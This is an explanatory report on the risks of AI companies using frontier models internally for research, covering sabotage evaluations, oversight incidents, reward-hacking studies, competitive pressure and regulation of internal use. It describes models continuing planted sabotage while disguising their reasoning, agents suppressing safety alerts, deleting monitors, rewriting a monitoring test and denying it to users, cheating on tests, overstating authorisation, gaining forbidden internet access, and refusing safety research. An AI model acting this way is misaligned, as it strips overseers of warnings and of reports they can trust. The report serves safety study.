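None of the four models in the 2026 study sabotaged the research unprompted. The automated graders flagged a few cases, but UK AISI reviewed them by hand and concluded that the graders were wrong. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research. In the earlier tests, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 had often refused, for example when the research would reduce models' autonomy. Refusals slow the work, but a company can see them and respond.

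Even for a model that misbehaves at random, 297 scenarios without sabotage are limited evidence. If each scenario counted as one independent trial, the result would show with 95% confidence that the model sabotages fewer than about 1 safety task in 100. If a company gave its agents 10,000 such tasks a month, they could still sabotage nearly 100 of them.

### Sabotage already under way

AISI also tested what a model does when sabotage has already begun. A separate model wrote realistic records of an agent starting to sabotage safety research. The testers cut each record off partway through and gave it to the model under test as the history of its own task. The model could then report and correct the sabotage, or actively continue it.

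| Model | Sabotage without prompting | Actively continued sabotage | Reasoning and output diverged in the relevant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% | No such cases |

The last column covers only cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of those cases, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought but presented its work as benign. In 1,000 tests whose records all contained such reasoning, a model that continued at the overall rate of 7% and disguised its work at this rate would continue the sabotage in 70 tests and disguise it in about 45. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the other models.

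A model may never inherit half-finished sabotage in real work, so continuation tests are weaker evidence than unprompted tests of how often models would start sabotage. Continuation tests are most relevant when several models share a project. For example, during a waiting period, an older model might work on an experiment for two weeks and then hand it over to the new model. If the older model had tampered with the experiment, the company would want the new model to report it.

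AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but it is still studying this. A more innocent possibility is that language models tend to continue any pattern they are given. That might account for the 7%, but it doesn't easily explain the disguise.

Anthropic also trusted Mythos Preview with a lot of freedom. In a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic wrote that the model had reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in early use, and that the company had therefore come to use it broadly, often with wider permissions and less human interaction than earlier models. In a risk report on the model, Anthropic said it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at that level of capability,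 but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Anthropic's trust may have been justified, since Mythos Preview did not sabotage anything unprompted. But impressions from everyday use would not have revealed how the model behaved in the continuation tests. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, so the problem does not get worse with every new model.

### How much recognising a test matters

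All four models could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from records of real use when it asked them to. This shows that they could recognise the tests, but not that they thought about this while working or changed their behaviour because of it.

Souly and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Separately, they showed models pairs of records and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The simulated company was convincing on ordinary coding tasks, where the best model picked the right record only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models judged the sabotage scenarios more likely than real use to be tests.

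So the task itself revealed that it was a test, and more realistic simulated files and messages would not entirely solve this. Souly and colleagues point out that this might not matter, because a model that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to change its successor's values will also suspect one when a real company asks, and should behave the same way. This argument is reasonable, but it weakens as companies give models more of this work, because a model then has more reason to believe the request is real.

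The result is weaker evidence against scheming if the model could recognise the scenarios as tests. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that a schemer would never sabotage a task it recognised as a test but would sabotage 1 in 10 of the others. If it recognised none of the 297 scenarios, it would almost certainly sabotage at least one. If it recognised 95% of them, it would have about a 23% chance of sabotaging none, and a clean record should lower people's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If it recognised all of them, a clean record should not change their estimate.

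AISI has since tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, with methods meant to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in June, reports that it did not compromise safety research in the unprompted tests and never fully refused to help. It partly refused in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% for Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7.

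Mythos 5 very rarely mentioned that it might be in a test. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's own examination found that the model was often aware of being tested or graded and did not always say so. A model that doesn't mention being tested may therefore still believe that it is.

### What agents have done in real work

In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while doing routine engineering. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), on October 3 a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback on Slack into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the monitor stalled, the agent at first decided that this instruction did not apply to automatic safety alerts. Another agent working under it agreed and warned against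 silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

In the other case, which OpenAI found on October 6, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new setup by copying an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent passed the job to a subordinate agent, it weakened this instruction, asking only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked the Astra agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

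OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, and neither run stopped automatically. The company had also seen several cases of agents starting new jobs with monitoring turned off. It has since told its automatic reviewer to block such attempts, and plans to shut down any type of job unless there is a good argument that its monitoring is adequate.

The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the agents may have done this out of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes ahead with its task and treats a safeguard as one more obstacle. Alternatively, the models may have some tendency to avoid being monitored. OpenAI plans to test for this with matched evaluations, by rerunning agents from the same point, and by examining the models' internal activity. If agents removed monitors much more readily than other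 code that was equally in the way, the benign explanation would look much weaker. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz doubts that over-persistence is benign. He praises OpenAI for pausing internal use of its long-running model earlier in the year. But he thinks a model shows the most classic alignment failure when it gets round restrictions to finish its task and this is obviously not what the user wants. This seems right for a model that works on monitors, since a company loses its warning of misbehaviour whether the model undermines a monitor to avoid being watched or only to finish the job.

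Even a broad domain restriction would probably have stopped only one of the two agents. Building evaluation tasks probably counts as AI research, so barring the model from all such work would have prevented the October 3 incident. The other agent removed a monitor while moving a program to a new setup, which sounds like ordinary engineering. Reliable permissions would have helped in both cases.

Anthropic has monitored its own staff's use of its models and found similar behaviour at a low rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started subordinate agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model seemed to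 be trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no long-running deception or deliberate underperformance.

At that rate, a company that monitored 10 million outputs a month would see up to 1,000 such cases. Even an isolated case can matter. Anthropic reports that the previous model, Mythos 5, told people it had tested some work from end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Either behavior would undermine a company's human checks, whatever the subject of the work.

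Newer models seem to behave better on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But a month after OpenAI published that result, an agent based on the same model removed the monitor and denied doing so.

### Cheating, and how it spreads

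Many of these incidents resemble reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in how people grade its work. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, published models' cheating rates across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

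With differences that large, the choice of model could matter more than the choice of task. If a company barred Gemini 3.8 Flash from safety research but used it everywhere else, the model would still cheat readily in that other work, unless the work offered fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

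Gray Swan also tests other weaknesses, and doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the rest. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks on them succeeded around 2.4% of the time, but another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate of cheating. An AI company choosing a model for research needs one that resists prompt injection and rarely cheats.

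Most such tests involve one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to particular tests. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit correct code and fail, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

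Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

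Seeing a teammate cheat successfully had a much larger effect. Among agents whose shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

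Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% once the system had accepted it. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds if the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% if they posted warnings.

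The results are limited because most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted one. However, Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

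OpenAI has seen something similar outside an experiment. Before the Hugging Face attack in July, agents in its cybersecurity tests found forbidden ways to reach the internet and shared them on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI says this helped other agents exploit its infrastructure. By July 4, the agents' activity had caused an outage. The security team blocked a known way for agents to gain extra permissions, removed exposed passwords and other credentials, and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board. The tests then resumed.

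Copying a shortcut is very different from scheming, but it can do similar damage to research. If an agent studying deception learns from another agent how to pass a test without doing the work, the company gets a false safety result even though neither agent was scheming. Restricting which agents can work in a domain offers little protection if the permitted agents read the same records as the excluded ones. For example, an older model allowed to do capabilities research could learn a shortcut from the records of a newer model that isn't.

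### Whether people would notice

We know about the incidents above because somebody noticed them, so they are probably not a fair sample of what models do. They over-represent easily noticed behaviour, such as causing an outage, and are weak evidence about sabotage by a careful model.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors were little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from honest research, with an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that auditors find a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

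Auditors who flagged 60% of sabotaged projects and 40% of honest ones would perform about this well. Suppose a company has 10,000 projects and a model has sabotaged 100 of them. The auditors would flag 60 sabotaged projects and 3,960 honest ones. The company would have to investigate about 67 flagged projects for each sabotaged one it found, and the auditors would miss the other 40 sabotaged projects.

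This also bears on AISI's finding that no model sabotaged research unprompted, because the finding depends on reviewers recognising sabotage. In the earlier version of its tests, the testers told the graders what good and bad work would look like in each scenario, which gave them an advantage over ordinary auditors. But Souly and colleagues found the graders hard to tune because there were no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune them on.

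Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but the newest models are getting better at evading them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing a hidden side task without detection. In both cases, the testers had set the model up to do this. The results show that the ability exists, which matters a good deal if a company relies on its monitors, but they don't show that either model would use it unasked.

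Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 grades work slightly more leniently when it knows that Claude wrote it. This could happen without copies colluding, but it is still a reason not to let a model approve its own research.

People can also see a warning sign and fail to realise what it means. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* highlights OpenAI's admission that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access, as early as late May, before the outage and the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's internal tests, by contrast, did not catch the recent incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Outside evaluators found them. Anthropic says its automated tests still cover groups of agents and very long tasks rather thinly. This gap matters because AI companies increasingly use agents in both ways.

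Outside evaluators also miss things. After Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the institute searched about 40,000 old records, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is also building real-time monitors.

### From one kind of work to another

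Whether a domain restriction helps depends on how misbehaviour is distributed across a company's work. Suppose a model cuts corners in 1 task in 100, whatever the subject, and a company gives it 10,000 tasks a month. If the company bars the model from 2,000 sensitive tasks, it can expect 80 incidents instead of 100. All of them will be in ordinary work, where they do less damage. If staff then give the model 2,000 more ordinary tasks, the company can expect 100 incidents again.

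If better training lowers the rate of incidents in the model's ordinary work to 1 in 10,000, a company in this position still has some reason to expect fewer incidents in research too.

Suppose the model is scheming and misbehaves only when the stakes are high. Barring it from sensitive work would prevent nearly all the harm, as long as it couldn't reach sensitive systems another way. But the company couldn't learn from the model's good behaviour elsewhere whether it was scheming. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of scheming should still think so whether the model had completed 100 tasks or 100,000 without misbehaving. Waiting would therefore give the company no more reason to admit the model unless it also gathered some other kind of evidence.

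Most of the observed misconduct consists of agents getting round restrictions in coding, in mathematics and in cybersecurity tests, usually to finish a task or raise a score. Nobody has published a clear case of a model that deliberately sabotaged important research while behaving well everywhere else. This is some evidence that models aren't doing so, particularly since many of the models that misbehaved wrote down what they were doing. The evidence is weaker because auditors are not good at recognising sabotage and models can recognise tests.

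Bad conduct in ordinary work is still informative, because bad habits can carry over from one kind of task to another. During the training of Mythos 5.1, some tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and the habit spread to computer tasks outside that training. Vaid found that after seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% otherwise. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. But the habit didn't carry over in the large networks, where no agent cheated on the second problem.

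Good conduct is a much less dependable guide, even for models that aren't scheming. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's 84 cases, but it cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios. If it cheated at that rate everywhere, it would have had only about a 3% chance of getting through Vaid's cases without cheating. The difference probably comes from the tasks, and someone who had seen only Vaid's results would have trusted the model too much.

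A company can therefore keep a model out of research because it behaved badly in ordinary work, but good behavior there isn't enough to let it in. For that, the company needs evidence from the research itself. It could, for example, give the model a mix of safety experiments that trusted staff have already done and similar ones whose results nobody knows yet, and treat all the new results as provisional. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would risk getting caught each time it falsified a result. A company that bars such models from all safety research couldn't run this trial.

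## Whether a company in a race can bear the cost

A company that keeps its newest model out of some work uses an older model there instead. How much it loses depends partly on how much worse the older model is, and partly on its rivals, who may be only a few months behind and have no duty to wait.

### How much worse an older model is

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. On that trend, the newest model's time horizon exceeds that of a model m months older by this factor:

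ratio = 2^(m / 3.6)

In 14 days, or 0.46 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^0.128, or about 1.09. A 14-day wait therefore leaves the older model with a time horizon 8 or 9% shorter than the newest one's.

| Age of the older model | Newest model's time horizon compared with the older one's | Older model's time horizon if the newest reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times as long | 24.7 hours |
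| 60 days | 1.5 times as long | 18.5 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8 times as long | 15.3 hours |
| Nine months | 5.7 times as long | 4.8 hours |

These figures are based on models improving smoothly, but companies finish them one at a time. If a company finishes a model every six months, a 14-day rule means it spends two weeks using the previous model, which is six months old and has about a third of the new one's time horizon. It loses nothing for the rest of the six months, so the average loss is about 5%, but staff would notice two weeks with a much weaker model far more than a small, steady handicap.

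The trend also comes mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. If neither the new model nor the old one can do a job well, the company loses little by waiting to use the new one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work inside AI companies is much harder for models than the benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's benchmark give figures more than 30 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have under those extrapolations. If time horizons in real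 work doubled only once a year, the newest model would handle tasks 1.7 times as long as a nine-month-old one, instead of 5.7 times, and waiting 14 days to use a new model would reduce the length of tasks a company's models could handle by less than 3%.

OpenAI's published figures allow a more direct estimate. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, or about 3.3 percentage points a month. At that rate, a 14-day wait would lower the share by about 1.5 points, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lower it by between 6 and 10. A nine-month-old model would presumably score below March's 23%. Some of the improvement may have come from staff learning to use the agents better, and a company would keep that part with an older model.

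Losing AI help altogether would hurt a company much more. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to avoid losing the best coding agents for a three-month period. The median researcher would have sacrificed 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

METR's work inside Anthropic gives another way to estimate this. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, and 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, then without that extra help it would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before, a loss of about 40% of its current pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports much higher estimates from Anthropic's own staff, who said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up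 is not the whole company's.

### How long a wait would delay automation

A small handicap can add up if it slows every generation of models. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones. The first is an AI system that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI R&D. The second is one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

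| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day estimates assume that the company follows the rule throughout the period of rapid automation. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

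The delay to the second milestone is longer than the wait itself because the wait applies again to each new model. However, the delays don't simply add up, as Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run shows. Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. (He thinks the true figure is a little higher.)

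If Naam is right that AI is improving more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, these delays may be overestimated, since waiting has less effect when models contribute less to research. The company would then give up less by waiting, but the public would also gain less time.

### How the wait compares with a company's lead

The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress depends on theirs. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered.

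Leads between American companies are harder to measure because each company keeps some of its best models to itself. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had seen. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A company that judges its lead by its rivals' public models could easily be wrong by a month or two.

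Suppose a company leads its nearest American rival by three months, and only the leader adopts a waiting period. With a 14-day wait, the leader still does its research with models about two and a half months ahead of the rival's. With a 90-day wait, the two companies' research models are about equally good. With a nine-month wait, the rival's research models are six months ahead and can handle tasks about three times as long as the leader's can.

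Lifland's estimates suggest that a 14-day wait would take about two weeks off the company's three-month lead by the time AI R&D was fully automated, and about four weeks by the later milestone. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take off about two months by the first milestone and eliminate the lead by the second. So one company can probably adopt a 14-day wait without its rivals' cooperation and stay ahead, but with a wait of 60 to 90 days it could lose first place. This fits Amodei's decision to adopt the short wait now and ask for a law before accepting the longer one.

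A company with no lead is worse off, since even a short wait would leave it using older models than its rivals. The calculation leaves out money, staff and computing power, any of which could matter more than a few weeks' difference between models.

### When one company waits and its rivals don't

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the race to build AI may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a stag hunt, each side does best by doing what the other does. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off does better to catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

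In Carlsmith's example, two countries are racing to build AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it, 60% if its rival does, and eventually 10% if neither rushes. To compare the first country's choices, suppose it values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared outcome at 75 and extinction at 0, and that each country is equally likely to win if both rush. The table gives the expected value of each choice to the first country.

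| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First country rushes | 35 | 50 |
| First country holds back | 20 | 67.5 |

The first country should rush if its rival rushes and hold back if its rival holds back. Rushing when the rival holds back becomes the better choice only if the first country dislikes its rival so much that it values a world led by that rival at less than about 11.

The result depends on the countries believing in the danger. A country that put the risk of extinction at 5% whatever anyone did would expect a payoff of 95 from rushing alone and about 71 from holding back together, so it would rush. Carlsmith makes the same point about real governments and companies, some of which may think the risk is imaginary.

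It also depends on trust. With the values in the table, the first country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that its rival will. An AI company has several rivals. If it has four and thinks each is independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all four will is 41%, which is below that threshold. If one defector is enough to restart the race, the company should rush, even though it thinks each rival will probably hold back.

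A 14-day wait has much lower stakes than the choice in the table. It would do little by itself to reduce the risk of extinction, but the company would also risk very little if its rivals didn't follow. Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint "burning a lead", because the company uses some of its lead for safety without falling behind, which it can do only until the lead runs out.

A company could also accept falling behind. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Carlsmith lists this among possible reasons to drop out of a race, along with the hope of setting a policy that others in the same position would follow. A company that dropped out could put more of its resources into safety research and share the results. But the companies that stayed in the race would still pose the danger it hoped to prevent.

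### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Amodei thinks a company in a race can adopt responsible practices without waiting for a law. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to adopt such practices first and use competition to spread them. He says many people join Anthropic because of one of these practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

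Amodei admits that the strategy conflicts with slowing down, because it works better for the leading company, and a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still woefully inadequate. Since Amodei concedes that the strategy also works to some extent from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic needs to be ahead. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

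Companies sometimes copy one another. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Naam points out that OpenAI, in turn, was the first to publish detailed figures on how well its agents do real research tasks, and that Google then published a similar chart, while Anthropic has released less.

A company that publishes figures and lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and staff time. A waiting period slows it down, and the companies are competing on speed, so rivals have a stronger reason not to copy that measure. Anthropic's rule is also too new to tell whether rivals will copy it.

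Häggström complains that there is hardly anything to copy. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he said he should have written 85. Amodei calls the rule a "first small step", and Lifland's estimates support both descriptions. The rule would delay full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks, which is very little time to solve alignment. It would still achieve more than the six-week postponement of pretraining, even though the postponement sounds like the bigger sacrifice.

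The rule is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure, because the delay is short. A company that gives up two weeks of a three-month lead shows it can organise a waiting period, but it hasn't yet had to choose between caution and staying ahead.

### A rule for every company

If every American company had to wait, none would lose ground to another by waiting. Carlsmith is therefore comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, since solving coordination problems is an ordinary job of government. With a law in place, a company would only have to trust the government to catch cheaters, instead of guessing what four rivals would do.

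The remaining competition would come from abroad. A shared wait of 60 to 90 days fits fairly well within the AI Futures Project's estimate of America's lead. American companies would still be doing research with models one to six months ahead of China's. By Lifland's estimates, the wait would delay their full automation of AI R&D by only about two months, although the delay to the second milestone could use up a four-month lead.

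A nine-month lag is longer than American companies' lead over Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not wait, American companies would still have the best models in the world, but the models they could use for research would be one to five months behind the newest Chinese ones. On METR's trend, the Chinese models could handle tasks about 1.2 to 2.6 times as long.

The AI Futures Project has several answers to this concern. Slower progress in America would also slow China, which would have less to copy. If China seemed about to overtake, the United States could speed up again. American companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined government, so China might get the most dangerous models soon after the Americans built them. If the companies used a slowdown to improve their security, America's lead at the most dangerous levels of capability could grow. These are good reasons to think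 America can tolerate some delay, but the group itself puts the limit at about a year without an agreement with China.

A waiting period is also a poor example of a rule that protects incumbents, though rules that the leading companies help to write are open to that criticism. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the law defined that as greater than anything already available, only the leader would have to wait, and a challenger catching up could use its newest model for research immediately.

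The charge is more convincing against the other parts of his proposed law. Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators could cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. It says a limit on computing power applies to every frontier company equally, and cheating is easier to prove. A fixed number of days has much the same advantages.

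### The employees' letter and the White House accord

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about automated AI research. They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

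The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive statements. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

Despite Gold's headline, the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was one reason so many people could sign. They did not have to agree about how dangerous AI was or whether the time to act had come. Their views differed considerably, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm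 than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

Schulman also valued the letter for making it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. That helps in a stag hunt, where each company's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. But a signature doesn't commit the signer's employer to anything, and a company could support developing brakes while intending never to use them.

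Two months later, on September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) is voluntary and has four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and has controls to stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

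None of these layers limits what a company may use its models for or how soon it may start. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the government may later turn the measures into law. If it does, six large companies will have had a head start in writing the rules for everyone else, so the charge that the accord protects incumbents has some force.

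### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, apply to a company's internal use of its models. So does the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which its signatories follow to comply with the EU AI Act. Maheshwari and colleagues say that all three require developers of frontier models to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use, and to report on those risks.

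None of the three excludes a model from any kind of work. A company can use a new model for capabilities research, safety research and security work on its first day, as long as the company has assessed the risks as its own plan requires. But if a company wrote a waiting period into its plan, its duty to follow the plan might make the wait enforceable.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined these rules as they stood in January 2026.

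| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for internal use | Must cover catastrophic risks, including models evading oversight | Same | Must cover the model's whole life cycle |
| Regular information for regulators | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | High-level description of the company's processes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kwon and Casper give none |
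| Who decides when a model has changed enough for a new assessment or disclosure | The company | The company | The company |

Kwon and Casper find three gaps. The first is in what the rules cover. Both American laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. The EU AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It also counts a company's own use as putting a model into service, so the exemption may or may not cover a model that does research for its developer. The EU Code partly closes this gap by covering a model's whole life cycle, but it lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

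The second gap is that regulators check at intervals while internal models change all the time. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. Each change may be too small to count under the company's own criteria, even if together they make the model much more capable. Quarterly reports are also infrequent compared with a waiting period, so a company could break a 14-day rule six times before its next report was due.

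Maheshwari and colleagues propose that companies instead write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use is safe. Such a report would reach regulators closer to when a waiting period would apply, but it would still rely on the company's account of its own model.

That reliance is the third gap. A regulator can usually learn about a public model from users, researchers and competitors, but internal use produces no such evidence. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, companies submit summaries that regulators have no independent way to check. New York does require large developers to register, but not to list their internal models. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

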